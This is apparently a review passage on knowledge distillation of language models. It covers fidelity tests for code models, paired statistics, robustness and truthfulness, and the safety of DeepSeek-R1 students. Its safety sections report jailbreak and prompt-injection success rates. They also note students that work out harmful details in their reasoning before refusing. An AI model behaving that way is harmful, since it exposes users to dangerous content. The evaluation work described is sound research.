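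Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, introduced MetaCompress, a set of four checks on whether a student behaves like its teacher. They applied it to students distilled from CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two models that classify code. The three distillation methods were Compressor, AVATAR and MORPH. Compressor shrinks CodeBERT from 476 megabytes to 3 megabytes.

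For each input, MetaCompress checks whether

- the student gives the same label as the teacher;
- the KL divergence between their probabilities is at most 0.5;
- the student gives the same label with at least 90% confidence whenever the teacher is at least 90% confident.

The fourth check sorts inputs by the teacher's confidence and compares the two models' accuracy within each group.

When the task was to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing, students disagreed with their teachers on only 3% to 7% of labels. The differences were much larger when the models had to decide whether a function contains a security vulnerability:

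| Teacher | Distillation method | Accuracy, teacher / student (%) | Different label | Divergence above 0.5 | Teacher's confident answers not matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | AVATAR | 61.7 / 60.6 | 29% | 0% | – |
| CodeBERT | Compressor | 61.7 / 59.2 | 32% | 11% | – |
| CodeBERT | MORPH | 61.7 / 59.4 | 33% | 15% | – |
| GraphCodeBERT | AVATAR | 60.8 / 59.3 | 36% | 31% | 62% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Compressor | 60.8 / 60.3 | 35% | 21% | 43% |
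| GraphCodeBERT | MORPH | 60.8 / 59.7 | 36% | 23% | 49% |

The last column has no values for CodeBERT because that teacher's confidence never reached 90%. Each of the six students came within 3 points of its teacher's accuracy but disagreed with it on the label for about a third of the functions. Two models with these accuracies and unrelated errors would disagree on about 48%.

MetaCompress's headline figure of "up to 62%" behavioural discrepancies is the worst result on one check. That check covers only functions on which the teacher was highly confident, and it counts cases where the student gave the same label with less confidence. For example, the teacher gave one vulnerability a probability of 0.99 and the student gave it 0.51. The teacher was right only 61% of the time overall, so lower confidence may sometimes have been an improvement. The disagreement on labels is stronger evidence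 that accuracy scores miss differences between the two models.

The checks can also miss differences between the student and the teacher. If the teacher gives two labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the student reverses them, the divergence is only 0.08, although the answer has changed. This explains how the AVATAR student of CodeBERT could pass the divergence check on every function while disagreeing on 29% of labels. The fourth check is meant to compare calibration, but its formula never uses the student's confidence, so a student that gave every answer a probability of 100% could pass it.

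### A paired comparison

In the complaints example, the student's loss depends only on the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. With b = 80 items that only the teacher gets right, c = 30 that only the student gets right, and n = 1,000,

loss = (b − c) / n = 0.05

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 0.0104

The loss is 5 points, with a 95% interval of 5 ± 1.96 × 1.04, or about 3 to 7 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would widen the interval to 1.2 to 8.8 points. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns against this mistake. It is easy to make because evaluation software often reports a separate standard error for each model.

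McNemar's test uses the same 110 items. If neither model were better, each would be equally likely to be the one that is right on a given item, like heads and tails in a coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version of this test, which calculates the probabilities directly instead of approximating them. For a split of 80 to 30, the two-sided p-value is about 0.000002. The loss is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value doesn't measure whether a 5-point loss matters to the company.

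*When LLMs get significantly worse* found that answers often change between runs of an uncompressed model, so some differences between the student's and teacher's answers are not caused by distillation. Running the teacher twice shows how much disagreement to expect from this source. The interval above covers only variation from the choice of test items. To include variation in training, the company would have to distil several students, and it should not count their answers to the same complaint as independent. *SemanticFold* (2026), a study of text compression inside language models, accounts for this dependence by resampling whole prompts, keeping each prompt's repeated results together.

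### Setting an acceptable loss in advance

Developers often describe the loss from compression as "negligible". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* points out that this is a claim of equivalence, which requires a stated margin, a statistical test and enough data. The lack of a statistically significant difference does not establish equivalence. In one of *SemanticFold*'s tests, accuracy fell by 5.3 points, with an interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 4.3. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes losses that most users would find unacceptable.

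The company should therefore set its limit before the test, based on what errors cost. Suppose it receives 1,000 complaints about new products each month, and its staff have time to correct 40 more errors than the teacher makes. The largest acceptable loss is then 4 points. The table shows the decision for this limit and two others, given the interval of 3 to 7 points:

| Largest acceptable loss | Position of the interval | Decision |
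|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Entirely above the limit | Reject the student |
| 4 points | On both sides of the limit | Undecided; collect more data or don't use the student here |
| 8 points | Entirely below the limit | Accept the student |

If the limit on the loss is 4 points, a larger test could show whether the student exceeds it. Testing about 4,100 complaints would narrow the interval to 1 point on either side of the estimate. If the measured loss were still 5 points, the company could reject the student.

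A limit on the net increase in errors lets the student's improvements offset its new errors. The student corrects 30 of the teacher's errors but misclassifies 80 complaints that the teacher classified correctly, about 10% of the teacher's successes. If some errors are worse than others, such as marking an urgent complaint as not urgent, the company should set a separate limit for those.

Wang sets no universal limits, because a calibration gap that is acceptable in a simple classifier might be dangerous in a medical assistant. This flexibility is sensible, but unless developers record their limits before testing, they could declare any loss acceptable after seeing the results.

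### The same small model without a teacher

To find out what distillation contributed, the company needs to compare the student with a control, because a comparison with the teacher cannot show this. The control is the same small model, with the same starting weights, data and amount of training, but trained only on the correct labels.

Suppose the control labels 70% of the 1,000 complaints correctly and agrees with the teacher on 84%. The student labels 73% correctly and agrees with the teacher on 89%, so distillation added 3 points of accuracy and 5 points of agreement. Most of the student's agreement with the teacher would have occurred without distillation. The evaluation should also include a paired comparison of the student and the control. If they give different labels for 150 complaints, the 95% confidence interval for the 3-point gain is 0.6 to 5.4 points, so the benefit of distillation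 could be very small.

Published studies that compare distilled students with ordinarily fine-tuned ones show that the benefit of distillation varies. *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Distillation for Code Understanding Tasks* (2025) trained students of five sizes, from 0.6 to 124 million parameters, and found that the distilled students consistently did better. Ramesh and colleagues found that distillation improved mathematical reasoning by 10.4% over ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.2% for one with 7 billion. A good score from the larger student would therefore be almost no evidence that its teacher helped.

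The control also matters for fidelity. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measures how much more often a distilled student agrees with its teacher than a control student does, where the control is trained on the same amount of data without distillation. In its tests, where teacher and student had the same design, larger increases in agreement went with larger gains in performance. Ramesh and colleagues found no such pattern, but the two results are compatible because they used raw agreement, which includes agreement the small model would have reached without distillation.

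A distilled student can be less like its teacher in some respects than a directly fine-tuned model is. Cui and Pei measured how closely the variation in a model's answers followed the variation in the teacher's. The control, a directly fine-tuned model, had an R² of 0.151, compared with 0.071 for a student distilled from single answers. Using five answers per question and the best refinement raised the student's R² to 0.152, about the same as the control's. Awal and colleagues did not include such a control, so their results do not show whether distillation brought the code students closer to their teachers than ordinary training would have.

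### A completed loss statement

Wang proposes that developers publish a Distillation Loss Statement with eight items. For the complaints model, with a limit of 4 points, it could read:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | The student marks customer complaints as urgent or not urgent. Staff read the urgent ones first. |
| Primary metric | Accuracy on ordinary complaints: 92% for both teacher and student. |
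| Critical off-metric capabilities | Accuracy on complaints about new products; reliable confidence, because staff check uncertain cases. |
| Preservation targets | The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for both labels, on ordinary complaints only. |
| Stress distributions | 1,000 complaints about products launched after the company collected the training data. |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | Accuracy is 73%, compared with the teacher's 78%: a loss of 5 points (95% interval 3 to 7). The student makes 80 new errors and corrects 30. It agrees with the teacher on 89% of labels, compared with 84% for the same model trained without a teacher. We did not measure calibration, resistance to deliberately altered complaints or variation between training runs. |
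| Accepted losses or intended divergences | We welcome the 30 corrections. We do not accept the loss on new products, because the test did not show that it is below our limit of 4 points. |
| Deployment implication | Use the student for ordinary complaints and the teacher for complaints about new products. Do not use the student's confidence to decide which cases staff check until we have tested its calibration. |

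## What distillation does to robustness and truthfulness

A student may be less robust than its teacher simply because it is smaller. Studies of robustness and truthfulness often don't compare the student with its starting model or with the same small model trained without a teacher, so the losses they report often have several possible causes.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Kannangara and Dutta blame shortcuts for the wider gap between students and teachers on OOD inputs. In natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, a student may learn from its training data that the answer is usually yes when the sentences share many words. Teachers also rely on such shortcuts for some examples, and ordinary distillation trains the student to copy these answers as closely as sound ones. The paper's tables contain scores for students only, so they do not show how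 wide the gap is.

The proposed remedy is to weight training examples by the teacher's consistency. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each example in up to five ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged. For instance, "The film was absolutely wonderful" becomes "The film was not disappointing at all". The student trains on every version. The teacher answers every version too, and D is the average disagreement between pairs of its answers. The weight of the example is

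w = exp(−D / τ)

where a smaller τ makes the weight fall more steeply. In question answering, two answers with no words in common have a disagreement of 1. Six versions make 15 pairs, which gives these weights:

| Teacher's answers to six versions | D | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Five the same, one different | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Three of one, three of another | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.002 |

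The weight multiplies only the KL term of the loss, so the student relies more on the correct label when the teacher is inconsistent. A teacher that gives the same wrong answer to all six versions still gets full weight. Kannangara and Dutta prove that the weighting reduces the influence of shortcuts on training, but the proof assumes that the effects of shortcuts average out across the versions. If a shortcut persisted in every version, the weighting would treat it as sound reasoning.

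The researchers distilled two student models, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and a much smaller DeBERTa. The table averages their results. Inference scores are accuracies, and question answering scores are F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Score (%) | Ordinary distillation | With rewritten examples | With rewritten examples and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, familiar data | 82.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
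| Inference, two OOD sets | 65.1 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Question answering, familiar data | 73.1 | 49.7 | 50.1 |
| Question answering, two OOD sets | 31.3 | 45.7 | 46.2 |

The full method improved OOD scores by 4.34 points on inference and 14.94 on question answering. The rewritten examples alone account for 2.60 and 14.48 of those points, so the weights added little, especially in question answering. One reason is that the weights were nearly equal at τ = 1. In a separate test with 5,000 training examples, lowering τ from 30 to 0.1 raised the two OOD question answering scores by 8 and 10 points. More unequal weights may therefore help more, although the researchers compared these settings on the test data.

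The improvement in question answering also came with a loss of 23 points on familiar questions. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the rewriting moved the training data away from the original distribution. Another possibility is that the students stopped recognising unanswerable questions. About half the questions in the familiar test set, SQuAD-v2, have no answer in the passage, so a student that always answered could score at most about 50%. If that happened, the students became more robust to new sources of text but more likely to invent answers.

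The study has no control model trained on the rewritten examples without a teacher, so the small models might have gained as much from the extra data alone.

Training settings can matter more than the method of distillation. Piskorz and colleagues compared off-policy distillation, in which the student trains on text generated by the teacher, with on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text and the teacher provides its own probabilities for each token. They distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, using medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks. The best average accuracy was 72% with on-policy training and 73% with off-policy. The learning rate, rather than the source of the text, largely determined how much the students' performance fell on seven unrelated benchmarks.

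On-policy training did help on harder versions of Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, but the advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. These harder puzzles are a different kind of unfamiliar input from the seven benchmarks, which test whether a student has forgotten earlier skills. A developer who tests only one kind could reach the wrong conclusion about on-policy training.

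### Safety of the DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek-R1 is a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek also released six students with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. Their weights are public, so outsiders can compare them with related models.

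*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested the students on CHiSafetyBench, which has multiple-choice questions about identifying risky content and open questions that a model should refuse. It compared each student with an instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen or Llama model, which the developer had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The scores for R1 are calculated from the paper's averages with and without R1.

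| Average score (%) | Instruction-tuned models | Students | DeepSeek-R1 | Students after added safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content identified | 76.2 | 74.0 | 71.4 | 83.1 |
| Risky questions refused | 60.7 | 59.4 | 67.6 | 66.9 |
| Responsible replies | 55.6 | 50.7 | 67.2 | 65.9 |
| Harmful replies | 5.6 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The six students' scores for identifying risky content fell by an average of 2.17 points, but two students improved, and individual changes ranged from a loss of 9.8 points to a gain of 7.3. The average change has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it is weak evidence of a general loss. The loss is clearer for discrimination, which all six students became worse at identifying, by 2 to 25 points. Harmful replies became less common overall, although two Qwen models that had given none began to give a few.

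These figures also do not show what distillation changed in most of the students. According to DeepSeek's documentation, only the 70-billion-parameter student started from an instruction-tuned model. The other five started from models without that training, so distillation could not have removed its effects. Comparing the students with instruction-tuned models still helps a developer choose between the two, but it cannot separate the effect of distillation from the effect of lacking safety training.

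The 70-billion-parameter student therefore gives the best before-and-after comparison. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared it with its starting model, Llama 3.3, and also tested R1 and R1's non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The first four rows give the share of cases the models handled safely, and the last two give attack success rates.

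| Result (%) | Llama 3.3 | Student | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 | 38.8 |
| Safe: requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 14.6 |
| Safe: misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 82.2 |
| Safe: phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 82.1 | 74.6 | 73.9 | 84.6 |
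| Successful prompt injections | 25.1 | 39.0 | 40.2 | 34.3 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced safety consistently in all their tests, but their results show a reduction in every test except jailbreaks, where the student resisted slightly more than Llama 3.3 did. The 27-point fall on the code interpreter test is large, but the 5-point fall on cyberattack requests could be chance with 377 prompts, if the two results are treated as independent.

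Distillation also gave the student written reasoning, which needs testing alongside its final answers. On the policy test, the reasoning was safe in 40.4% of cases, compared with 46.0% for the final answers. Sometimes the student worked out harmful details in its reasoning and then refused to give them in its answer. If a product shows the reasoning to users, grading only the final answers will understate the risk.

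### Distillation, reasoning or missing safety training

The comparison between R1 and V3 suggests that reasoning training is partly responsible. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, not by distilling it from a larger model, and R1 still differs from V3 in much the same way as the student differs from Llama 3.3. R1 handles cyberattack requests and code interpreter misuse less safely than V3, and is more vulnerable to prompt injection but less vulnerable to jailbreaks. The student may have acquired this pattern along with the reasoning. But R1 and V3 may also have had different safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning training.

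Fine-tuning of any kind could also have weakened the student's safety. Zhou and colleagues favour this explanation and cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the user means no harm. If they are right, the same amount of training on ordinary text, without a teacher, might have done similar damage.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each student on about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with step-by-step reasoning. The students then did better than the instruction-tuned models on all four average measures, so their size and new reasoning ability did not prevent safe behaviour. This suggests that they had mainly lacked safety training. Their reasoning ability changed little. Scores on a mathematics test changed by between −3.1 and +1.1 points, and scores on a coding test fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

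The size of the safety improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The training examples covered areas that CHiSafetyBench also tests, such as discrimination, and the researchers did not test whether the repaired students refused harmless requests more often. The paper also reports that refusals rose by 18.39 points across all seven R1 models, but the difference between its own figures (60.54% before and 68.93% after) is 8.39 points.

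An experiment could separate the three explanations by fine-tuning copies of one instruction-tuned model on equal amounts of the teacher's reasoning, the teacher's answers without reasoning, or reasoning from another source. Adding safety examples to half of the runs would show whether they prevent the losses. Without such a comparison, the evidence for adding safety training after distillation is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why the students need it.

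### The robustness collapse in aiXamine

Deniz and colleagues report a much larger loss for two smaller R1 students. The table shows scores from their suite, aiXamine, where higher is better.

| Model | Adversarial robustness | OOD robustness | Jailbreak robustness | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 79.4 | 55.4 | 62.0 |
| R1 student based on Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 10.0 | 43.9 | 45.8 |
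| R1 student based on Qwen2.5 14B | 7.9 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 52.4 |
| R1 student based on Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 86.4 | 59.4 | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.2 | 86.2 | 51.8 | 74.9 |

Deniz and colleagues attribute this "robustness collapse" to off-policy training. A student that trains on the teacher's text minimises −log p(y | x), where y is the teacher's answer to the prompt x. This loss is smallest when the student gives that answer a probability of 1. They argue that this makes the student too certain, so a small change to the input can flip its answer. On-policy training would let the student learn from its own mistakes, but it requires teacher and student to share a vocabulary.

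This explanation has several problems. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same loss and usually does not make a model collapse. When similar prompts have different answers in the training data, the loss is smallest if the student's probabilities match the frequencies of those answers, such as 70% and 30%. The explanation also has to account for the Qwen3 student, which did not collapse. Piskorz and colleagues found no general advantage for on-policy training, though they measured accuracy rather than resistance to attacks, and their students learned from the teacher's full probabilities.

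Deniz and colleagues support their account with hidden states from 50 altered film reviews. The average cosine similarity with the original model's hidden states was only 0.09 and 0.07 for the two collapsed students, compared with 0.83 and 0.53 for students made by IDA, a different distillation method. The R1 students' hidden states changed a great deal, but this does not show that their predictions became too certain. The researchers recorded each hidden state at the end of the prompt, where a reasoning model is about to start its reasoning and an ordinary model is about to answer, so some difference would be expected even between two equally robust models.

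The scores are suspiciously low. Most of these tests have only two possible answers, so a student that guessed would get about half of them right. A score of 2.6 suggests that the student rarely gave an answer that the scoring software recognised. One possible cause is the limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, which could cut off a reasoning model before it answered. Reading the replies would show whether this happened. Testing the student on the unaltered sentences would help show whether it has a general problem or a particular weakness against attacks.

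The Llama student also started from the version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, so the fall from 56.9 to 2.6 is not a true before-and-after comparison. The low scores are poor evidence that off-policy distillation destroys robustness, though they still justify testing such a student before using it.

### Students that match or beat their teacher

The Qwen3 student scores within 2 points of R1 on both altered and unfamiliar inputs, and 7.6 points higher on jailbreak robustness, although R1 has more than 80 times as many parameters. Deniz and colleagues do not list a score for Qwen3 8B before distillation, so the student may already have been this robust, in which case distillation preserved its robustness but did not transfer any from R1.

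On the Chinese safety tests, four of the six students also identified risky content better than R1, scoring 76% to 83% against R1's 71.4%. But all six refused fewer risky questions than R1 did. The best student refused 62.9% of them, compared with 67.6% for R1.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-parameter student handled 22.3% of cyberattack requests safely, compared with 7.4% for its teacher, R1. Its starting model, Llama 3.3, scored 27.1%, so the student probably kept some of that model's safe behavior, and a closer copy of R1 would have been less safe on these requests.

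### Truthfulness

The Qwen3 student is almost as robust as R1 but much less reliable on facts. Its hallucination score, where higher is better, is 54.3, compared with R1's 74.9. Part of the gap is probably due to size, because a small model can store fewer facts. In the Qwen3.5 family, which Deniz and colleagues also tested, scores rise from 32.0 for a model with 0.8 billion parameters to 71.5 for one with 27 billion.

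Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, argue that distillation can also make a student overconfident. They point to teachers that give misleading guidance. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer s and training reduces

log (student's probability of s ÷ teacher's probability of s)

An answer has a low loss when the teacher assigns it a high probability, so the student learns to write more answers like it. Zhan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from small Gemma-3 and Qwen3 students, then compared the loss on right and wrong answers to the same question. Wrong answers had the lower loss in 21.7% to 65.6% of questions, depending on the task and the models.

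A larger teacher did not always help. On a set of difficult specialist questions, the share rose from 59.7% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher to 65.6% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

These figures may partly reflect the length of the answers, because the loss adds up over tokens. If each token adds 0.1 on average, a wrong answer of 100 tokens has a loss of 10 and a right answer of 200 tokens has a loss of 20, even though the teacher's predictions fit both equally well per token. Comparing average losses per token would show how much length matters.

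The figures also describe the teacher's guidance, not the confidence of the students it trains. Misleading guidance could plausibly lead to overconfident hallucination. For example, when a teacher confidently states an obscure birthday it knows, a student too small to remember the date may learn only to state dates confidently. To test this, researchers could compare the student's calibration with that of the same model trained without a teacher.

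Zhan and colleagues propose correcting the teacher before distillation by training it further with a reward for giving good answers, staying close to its original behaviour and writing text to which the student assigns high probability. Students of the adjusted teachers did better than students trained by ordinary distillation. Reversing the last part of the reward produced a teacher that still performed well, but its students' performance collapsed. A company could use this to stop competitors from copying its model. A teacher's own benchmark scores therefore do not show whether it will produce a good student.

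Truthfulness can also fall by several points during training without a teacher model, as it did when Paramkusham fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on healthcare and finance data. A fall of a few points after distillation may therefore be an ordinary effect of further training.

### Repairing truthfulness after distillation

A company that downloads a student often has no access to its original training data. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, developed a repair for this situation. It uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and a substitute collection of ordinary text. The new parameters are

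θ_new = θ − β (G + λI)⁻¹ g

Here θ denotes the student's parameters, and subtracting the gradient g makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The matrix G, estimated from the substitute text, measures how much each parameter change would affect the student's ordinary output. Its inverse shrinks changes that would disturb that output. β sets the size of the repair, λ keeps the calculation stable, and I is the identity matrix.

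The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 students with 120 to 760 million parameters and on Qwen students with 200 million to 1.2 billion. For the GPT-2 students, they report log-odds improvements of 1.58% to 4.77% on TruthfulQA and 5.32% to 8.55% on a test of everyday moral judgement. Perplexity on the original task rose by at most 1.56%. These percentages compare each student before and after the repair, so they do not measure how much truthfulness the student lost during distillation.

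The log-odds compare the model's probabilities for the two answers, averaged over tokens. An answer with probability P has odds of P / (1 − P). If the true answer has a probability of 0.5 and the false one 0.4, their odds are 1 and 0.67, and the log-odds are log (1 / 0.67), or 0.41. Higher is better by this formula, but the caption of the results table says that lower is better. The table probably reverses the sign, since Shubham and colleagues describe the changes as improvements.

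A 5% improvement in log-odds does not mean 5% more true answers, and its practical effect depends on the starting value. The training objective treats log-odds of r as a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ʳ) that the model prefers the better answer. On that basis, a 5% improvement has these effects:

| Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Preference for the true answer before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2.10 | 88.1% | 89.1% |
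| 0.20 | 0.21 | 55.0% | 55.2% |
| −0.20 | −0.19 | 45.0% | 45.3% |

In the last row, the model still prefers the false answer after the repair. For a single question, an 8.55% improvement changes the probability by at most about 2 points, whatever the starting value, and a 4.77% improvement by at most about 1 point. An average over many questions could hide larger changes on some of them. Comparing how often the teacher, the student and the repaired student prefer the true answer would show how much is lost in distillation and how much of that loss the repair recovers.
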